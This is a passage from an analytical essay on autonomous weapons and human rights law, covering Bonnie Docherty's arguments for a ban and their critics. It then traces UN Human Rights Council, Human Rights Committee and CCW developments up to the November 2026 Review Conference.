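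Her argument about the manufacturer relied on American law. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from suits over design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor had disclosed any dangers known to it but not to the government. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court applied a separate exception for combat to the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down, and held that the victims were owed "no duty of reasonable care".

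The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the combat exception in April 2026. A suicide bomber employed by the contractor Fluor wounded an American soldier, Winston Hencely, at a base in Afghanistan in 2016, and Hencely sued the company under South Carolina law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor*. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* explained that the justices let the suit proceed, by six votes to three, because Hencely accused Fluor of conduct the Army had not authorized. The exception now blocks such suits only where a court can fairly treat the conduct as the military's own. The ruling helps victims of a manufacturer that ignored its instructions, but it does little for victims of a machine that was built exactly to order and then did something unexpected, the case Docherty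 worried about most.

The immunity argument also fits policing poorly. The combat exception does not apply to an ordinary police operation, and the *Boyle* rule concerns specifications approved by the federal government, not those of a city police force buying its own robot. Docherty also did not discuss crimes of recklessness or negligence, such as manslaughter, which might apply to an officer who sent an unreliable machine to the man's door. The state could still compensate his family. The gap she describes is mainly in holding individuals to blame, and it is narrower than "no remedy" implies.

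The philosopher Vincent Müller (2016) accepts that some gap in responsibility would remain but denies that this justifies a ban. In *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, he imagines a bridge over a river that is usually two metres deep and has not exceeded five metres in 200 years. An eight-metre flood brings the bridge down, and nobody is to blame, because the engineers took due care. He thinks weapons should meet a similar standard, with technical rules for manufacturers and criminal penalties for breaking them. He also expects the machines' digital records to make it easier than it is now to establish who was responsible for a wrongful killing.

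Human Rights Watch answered arguments of this kind by saying that accountability deters future crimes and recognizes victims as people who were wronged, which compensation alone cannot do. Weapons, unlike bridges, are also built to kill. Still, an officer who shoots someone through an honest and reasonable mistake may escape conviction too, so the law already allows some killings to go unpunished. How much worse machines would be depends on how often they did things their users could not foresee. Docherty strengthens her case in her 2025 study by noting that developers often cannot reconstruct why a system that uses deep learning, the technique behind much modern AI, produced a particular result. A record might then show what the machine detected and when it fired, but not why.

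Müller's defence may not even cover the man in the doorway. He writes that using these weapons outside a war "is a crime in any case", although he seems to be thinking of targeted killings abroad. He also concedes that identifying whether an individual is a combatant will be very difficult for machines for some time, and his best examples are tanks, ships and submarines.

### Dignity

The dignity argument depends least on the state of technology. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights opens by recognizing the "inherent dignity" of all people, and the Covenant derives its rights from that dignity. Docherty took dignity to mean that everyone has a worth that deserves respect. She concluded that because a machine cannot comprehend the value of a life or the significance of its loss, letting it decide whom to kill conflicts with the victim's dignity.

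In 2014 Docherty gave the dignity argument only a few paragraphs. The 2025 version makes an important premise explicit: whether a killing respects dignity depends on the process behind it as well as the result, and whoever carries out that process must understand what a life is worth. She also argues that the weapons reduce people to data points. Developers prepare a weapon to recognize human targets long before it encounters any particular person, so nobody considers that person's life when the weapon is designed or when it fires.

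A bullet understands nothing either, but nobody thinks every shooting is therefore an affront to dignity. Docherty's argument works only if the machine replaces the person who decides, rather than serving as that person's tool. That is plausible when an officer sends a machine into a crowd to find its own targets, but less plausible when a commander has chosen the target area and knows who is there. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates may know less about its victims than that commander.

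Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, supports a ban but doubts that the case for it should rest on dignity. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019), she agrees that the weapons offend dignity but says that other weapons do too. On some accounts of dignity all war violates it, and on others any weapon that causes extreme suffering does. She also discusses the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher's view that the weapons could violate civilians' dignity by terrifying them, which remotely controlled drones can also do. Another critic, Ariadna Pop, thought campaigners had not explained why dignity rules out killing by machine, and suggested that they stop using the concept.

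Sharkey prefers to argue from what machines cannot do, such as reliably distinguish civilians from combatants. She sees no good reason to expect them to develop moral understanding. If she is wrong about their abilities, her preferred argument will fail before the dignity argument does. Docherty commented on an early version of Sharkey's paper, and in 2025 she quoted Sharkey on robots' lack of empathy, but she did not directly answer the point about other weapons. Docherty can fairly reply that she has never relied on dignity alone, which Sharkey advises against.

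### The same premises as Heyns, a different conclusion

Docherty quoted Heyns in support of all three parts of her 2014 argument. She cited his view that robots handle quantitative questions better than qualitative ones, his statement that a weapon for which nobody can be responsible is "abhorrent", and his remark that machines lack morality and mortality. She did not examine his proposals for closing the accountability gap. One of them was to assign responsibility in advance, but she said it would be unfair to convict people for what they could not foresee, which counts against that proposal.

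Heyns and Docherty also wanted different things from a moratorium. Heyns asked the Council for a "collective pause worldwide", according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. Docherty also urged states to adopt the moratoria he proposed, but as a step towards a treaty banning the weapons in all circumstances.

The disagreement is partly about whether states would respect narrower rules. Human Rights Watch recalled that defenders of cluster munitions said armies could lawfully fire them at a military target in an unpopulated desert. Armies then used them in populated areas, including in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. This argument is a better answer to Schmitt's desert example than any claim about what machines can recognize. It is also a prediction about how governments will behave, and it applies less well to a ship's missile defence system than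 to a small armed drone that any police force could buy.

### What the 2025 study adds

*A Hazard to Human Rights* keeps the three original arguments and adds peaceful assembly, non-discrimination and privacy. Peaceful demonstrators may wear helmets and gas masks or carry mock weapons, and a machine policing a protest would have to distinguish someone who started a fight from someone defending himself. The Basic Principles forbid the police to use firearms to disperse a non-violent assembly. Docherty also argues that the mere possibility of facing such machines could deter people from protesting.

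As evidence of discrimination, Docherty cites a test of three commercial systems that identify a person's gender. Their error rates were no more than 0.8 per cent for light-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women they were over 20 per cent in one system and over 34 per cent in the other two. A system trained on military records, in which most combatants are male, might also classify male civilians as fighters too readily. Engineers can reduce some of these errors with better data, but more data does not always help. In another test Docherty cites, a model wrongly predicted that a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair would move forwards, and its confidence in that prediction rose as it was given more examples.

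Better data would also require more surveillance, often of the groups whom existing systems serve worst. A state may interfere with privacy only if the interference is necessary for a legitimate aim and proportionate to it, and she argues that mass data collection for these weapons would fail both tests. Her reasoning is partly circular, because she doubts that the aim is legitimate on the ground that the weapons would violate other rights. Her privacy argument also applies to software that only recommends targets to a human, which she acknowledges needs much the same data, but it hardly applies to a system that looks only for incoming missiles.

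### If the machine made no errors

A machine that never misidentified anyone and never used more force than the law allowed would remove most of these objections. It would pass the three tests for police killings. It would kill no one unlawfully, so the accountability gap would not matter. Unequal error rates would disappear, although a government could still send its machines mainly against minorities, as Thompson Chengeta, an international lawyer who worked on Heyns's report, expects. Protesters might still be afraid, and the developers would still have collected the data.

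Docherty says explicitly that the dignity objection would apply even to a machine that made no errors, though she considers such a machine extremely unlikely. The objection based on the right to life would apply to it only if a killing is arbitrary simply because a machine chose the victim, as Asaro held. Docherty's main argument about that right rests instead on the mistakes machines would probably make.

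The treaty she proposed in 2025 distinguishes between types of weapon, unlike the absolute ban she proposed in 2014. It would cover all weapons that select and attack targets based on sensor data, in policing as well as war, and would require "meaningful human control" over any use of force. Roughly, this means a person must understand the weapon, limit where and for how long it operates, and be able to intervene. States would ban systems that by their nature operate without such control and systems that target people, and would regulate the rest. Missile defences could therefore remain in use under human control, which settles a question Heyns had left open.

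The ban on targeting people is harder to justify. Docherty argues that a machine would identify people by proxies such as weight, heat or sound, which dehumanizes them and invites discrimination. But a system that targets tanks also kills the people inside, and her treaty would permit it under meaningful human control. If such control is enough to respect the dignity of a tank's crew, she needs to explain why it would not be enough for a soldier on foot.

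## Human rights law in the two forums, 2014 to November 2026

Heyns returned to the Human Rights Council in June 2014 with a report mainly about the use of force by police. It has four paragraphs on autonomous weapons, which appear in full in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report of the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2014). He welcomed the CCW talks as "an important and serious step forward", but thought a lasting solution was less likely if either disarmament or human rights diplomats worked on the problem alone. His experience with drones also led him to expect that states would use the weapons outside recognized armed conflicts. He therefore asked the Council to "remain seized" of the issue, UN language for keeping it on the agenda, and to make its voice heard during the disarmament talks.

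Heyns was asking for much less than he had a year earlier. Reaching Critical Will's *Killer robots in the 26th Human Rights Council* (2014) reported that he had repeated his call for moratoria in these paragraphs, but they do not contain one.

The day before he presented the report, Heyns spoke at a campaign event in Geneva. According to WILPF's *Discussing Killer Robots at the Human Right Council* (2014), he described three gaps in the laws of war that human rights law could fill. Human rights law protects the dignity of everyone in a war, including combatants. It also covers counterterrorism operations that fall short of armed conflict, and police machines that fire tear gas or give electric shocks. The CCW would not cover those police machines, because its talks concern lethal weapons and its rules apply only in armed conflict.

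### What the Council did in 2014

Fewer states were interested this time. By WILPF's count, nine of the 32 speakers on 12 June mentioned autonomous weapons. WILPF missed at least one, because UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Discusses Extrajudicial and Summary Executions and Internally Displaced Persons* (2014) records Indonesia asking Heyns how states could formulate the international standards he wanted. Brazil, Pakistan and the Organization of Islamic Cooperation agreed that the Council should keep considering the issue. The United Kingdom said the Council was the wrong place to discuss the legal framework for any weapon system, and Australia and the United States also preferred disarmament forums.

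Two weeks later, Sweden introduced its promised resolution on executions, *Mandate of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2014), and the UN Human Rights Council adopted it without a vote. In it, the Council "notes with appreciation" three of Heyns's reports, including the one "on lethal autonomous robotics", and invites states to give "due consideration" to their recommendations. National moratoria were among those recommendations, so the Council had in effect asked states to consider a moratorium without saying whether it wanted one. It did not invite the High Commissioner to convene a panel of experts or say that it would remain seized of autonomous weapons in particular.

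The resolution also extended the Special Rapporteur's mandate for three years. WILPF took some hope from a passage about situations in which "early action might prevent further deterioration", but the passage refers to serious situations of unlawful killing in general.

The Council seems never to have gone further on either of Heyns's main proposals. Docherty's 2025 study, *A Hazard to Human Rights*, ends with a chronology of UN documents on autonomous weapons, which lists no call by the Council for moratoria and no report by the panel Heyns proposed.

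### Heyns comes round to a ban

Heyns himself went further. In February 2016 he and Maina Kiai, the Special Rapporteur on freedom of peaceful assembly, reported to the Council on how police should manage demonstrations. According to the chronology in Human Rights Watch's study, they called for a prohibition on autonomous weapons that do not require meaningful human control. They wrote that even weapons an officer fires by remote control should "only ever be used with the greatest caution" at an assembly. That September Heyns told the General Assembly that states should ban autonomous weapons without meaningful human control over their critical functions, because such weapons would violate the rights to life and dignity and leave nobody accountable.

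In 2013 Heyns wanted a pause while experts studied the question. By 2016 he agreed with Docherty that states should eventually ban weapons that nobody controls, and his grounds were the three she had set out in 2014. This does not show that she persuaded him, since his 2013 report already drew on Asaro.

Later UN experts mostly followed Heyns. Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner for Human Rights, repeated in 2020 that police should never use fully autonomous weapons at an assembly, whether lethal or less lethal. Tendayi Achiume, the Special Rapporteur on racism, was concerned about their use against migrants at borders. Gerard Quinn, who reported on disability, doubted that a machine could tell whether someone with an unusual facial expression or an assistive device was a threat. In 2024 Morris Tidball-Binz, who by then held Heyns's old post, proposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons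 that target people. He also asked states to pledge voluntarily not to use autonomous weapons at home.

Of the proposals in these later documents, Tidball-Binz's pledge is the closest to Heyns's national moratorium. A government could make the pledge without waiting for either forum. However, all these experts speak in a personal capacity, and a state does not break any rule by ignoring them.

### The Human Rights Committee

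The Human Rights Committee carries more legal weight, because it interprets the Covenant, which states have already ratified. Its general comments do not bind states, but lawyers treat them as authoritative readings. In General Comment 36, on the right to life, which Human Rights Watch dates to 2019, the Committee says that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions, including who is legally responsible for their use. The Committee therefore says that states should not develop them and put them into operation, in war or in peace, "unless it has been established that their use conforms with article 6" and other relevant international law.

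The Committee's position resembles Heyns's in 2013 more than Docherty's. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the weapons and accepts that they might meet it. The Committee does not say who must be satisfied. If each government decides for itself, one that trusts its own tests can go ahead, much as it can after an Article 36 review. The comment also leaves open Asaro's question of whether a killing is arbitrary simply because a machine chose the victim. If it is, no test could establish that a weapon conforms with Article 6, and the word "unless" would have no purpose.

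The Committee was firmer about demonstrations. In General Comment 37 (2020), on peaceful assembly, it wrote that police "must never" use fully autonomous weapons that can apply lethal force to participants without meaningful human intervention. It made no exception for weapons that perform well. The rule applies only to assemblies, not to home raids or border patrols, but it is the clearest statement on these weapons from any body that interprets a human rights treaty.

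### The Council's study of military technology

The Council returned to the subject in 2022. Austria, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Panama, Peru and Uruguay, none of them then a member of the Council, proposed a resolution on military technology, which the Council adopted on 7 October as resolution 51/22. The draft, the UN Human Rights Council's *Human rights implications of new and emerging technologies in the military domain* (2022), refers to "certain forms of automated decision-making" without naming autonomous weapons, and calls it imperative that "the human element remains central in the use of force". It describes human rights law and the laws of war as "complementary and mutually reinforcing", which contradicts the view that only the laws of war govern weapons. In the last line, the Council decides to "remain seized of the matter", as Heyns had asked it to do eight years earlier.

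The resolution had little practical effect. The Council asked its Advisory Committee, a standing group of experts, for a study to be ready in 2025. This was the closest the Council came to the panel Heyns had wanted, but he had asked for a framework within a year. The Committee had three years to examine the human rights implications of a much wider range of technology. Its draft of February 2025 discussed how autonomous weapons could affect the rights to life, privacy and a remedy, among others.

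When the Council discussed the study that September, India made an argument that Heyns had heard in 2013. Its delegate said that "it is international humanitarian law—not human rights law" that governs these technologies in the military domain, and that the CCW was the right forum (Permanent Mission of India, *Statement by India under Agenda Item 5*, 2025). That view conflicts with the Human Rights Committee's General Comment 36, which applies the right to life to the weapons in wartime too. India's argument is also limited to the "military domain", so it does not cover a police force that buys the same machine.

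Volker Türk, the High Commissioner for Human Rights, was still urging states to act when he addressed the Council on 15 June 2026. *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes'*, an AFP report in Space War, quotes him as saying that after years of UN warnings about lethal autonomous weapons, "This reality is now upon us." Much of his evidence, though, concerned drones, which can be autonomous but in many cases have a human operator. It included drone strikes that had killed more than 1,000 civilians in Sudan between January and May.

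### How consensus works in the CCW

Human rights law had some support in the CCW from the start. At the first meeting of experts, in May 2014, Croatia, Egypt, the Holy See, Mexico, Sierra Leone and South Africa noted its relevance, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Reaching Critical Will also lists Brazil. Brazil insisted, as it had the previous November, that the CCW process should not stop the Human Rights Council or other UN bodies from acting within their own mandates.

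These states could raise human rights law in the discussion but could not put it into an agreed text by themselves. In the CCW, the chair presents a text and asks whether anyone objects, and the meeting adopts it if nobody does. If one delegation objects, the text fails or the chair has to change it, however many states support it. An opponent seldom needs to veto a whole document, because the threat of an objection is usually enough to remove a sentence. It can make this threat at several stages, since states need consensus for the mandate that starts the talks, the report that ends them and any protocol that follows.

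The CCW's consensus rule is useful because the United States and Russia, which are among the states with the technology, will have accepted the wording of anything the CCW agrees on. A new protocol would still bind only the states that chose to join it.

In 2023 CCW states asked the Group of Governmental Experts, which had taken over from the informal meetings, to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording left open whether the result would be a treaty or something weaker. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) explains that the Dutch chair drafted a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

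### The case for a forum that votes

By then Docherty had argued for moving the negotiations. In *A Hazard to Human Rights*, published earlier that year, she called for a forum that commits states to a common purpose, decides by voting, sets clear deadlines and includes civil society. The treaty she proposed would also cover policing, which is difficult to include in a convention about armed conflict.

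The General Assembly does not need consensus to adopt a resolution. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on the weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and a year later it adopted another by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Under a consensus rule, any one of those three opponents could have blocked the second resolution, which set up consultations in 2025 for states and other interested groups. Docherty valued the resolutions partly because they gave states room to discuss human rights law in more depth. However, a government gives up very little by voting for more discussion, and the resolutions did not start treaty negotiations.

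The Assembly also arranged exchanges on military AI in June 2026. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch's briefing for them, called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. Like Heyns's moratorium, it would last until states had put safeguards in place. But the briefing deals with software that advises human commanders and leaves autonomous weapons to the separate treaty campaign. It also shows how hard it is to keep human rights law in view when the subject is war. It invokes both human rights law and the laws of war, but most of its detailed legal analysis concerns precautions, distinction and proportionality under the laws of war.

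One objection to Docherty is that a treaty adopted by vote may bind few of the countries most likely to build advanced autonomous weapons. By her count, at least 129 countries support a binding instrument, so a vote would probably succeed, but the likely builders could stay out. Their rivals might then hesitate to give up a weapon that an enemy was free to use. A CCW text that the main military powers accept could do more good in a war than a stricter one that they ignore.

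This reply is strong for armies but much weaker for police. A government that forbids its own police to use autonomous weapons gives no advantage to a foreign rival, and its citizens are safer whether or not Russia or the United States signs. A treaty without the main military powers could therefore achieve the most on police use, which is also the use the CCW is least able to regulate. However, the governments most likely to send machines against demonstrators are also among the least likely to join, whatever the voting rule.

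### Four days in September 2026

Despite her doubts about the forum, Docherty was in Geneva on 1 September 2026 for the experts' final session. The draft contained much that she wanted. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, praised the draft's prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, and its specific measures for human judgement and control, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). But the draft did not ban weapons that target people. The ICRC warned that such weapons might spread to policing, where their use would probably be incompatible with human rights law.

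The ICRC proposed to prohibit developing or using, "in all circumstances", weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. This would indirectly but effectively protect demonstrators, even if the text did not mention human rights law, because police could not buy machines that target people if no state were allowed to develop them.

In her statement, published by Human Rights Watch as *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Docherty asked states to adopt the draft in its current form or a stronger one. She welcomed a reference to compliance "with applicable international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law) as recognition that other law, including human rights law, also applies. She wanted a ban on weapons that target people and explicit references to human rights law, but said these changes "can wait for negotiations".

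It was a reasonable compromise, since a demand for more might have given opponents a reason to reject the whole text. But it depended on a few general words staying in the text until negotiations began, and they were removed. According to Human Rights Watch, the draft had covered all applicable international law, but when the session ended in the early hours of 5 September, the final report covered only the laws of war. The organization blamed "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions, but did not say which state had asked for which cut.

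Other deletions affected the human rights case less directly. The states removed references to design and development, the stages at which Docherty thinks mass data collection would violate privacy. They also removed the requirements that a weapon be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, which bear on her argument about accountability. The report kept the principle that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement.

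The number of states supporting negotiations had meanwhile grown to 76, including 70 parties to the CCW. Those 70 were a majority of the convention's members, but its rules do not allow decisions by majority vote.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva on 16 November for the Review Conference. Deen (2026) reported in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called in a video message for a binding treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The talks ran past their deadline and ended early on Saturday 21 November.

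AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) quotes the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoni, as saying that the 128 parties "agreed to launch the elaboration of an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". They will do this work over the next two years. Thoni said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate". The change matters because "negotiate" suggests a treaty that states will sign, while "elaborate" could also apply to a set of guidelines.

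The parties did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes this to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) adds that the experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be binding. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, described the mandate as "watered-down", and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called the outcome "disappointing".

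Thoni did not mention human rights law in his account of the mandate. He told AFP that the work should establish which weapons states can forbid "according to international humanitarian law" and which they can regulate. The CCW's first mandate, in 2013, did not mention human rights law either, but that left the question open. This time the experts deleted a phrase that covered it, and a government that wants to keep human rights law out can now cite the deletion as a deliberate choice.

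The Covenant still applies to the states that have ratified it, whatever the CCW produces. Supporters of human rights law can also propose the missing words again before 2028, but they will need the consent of every party, including whichever states had the words removed in September.
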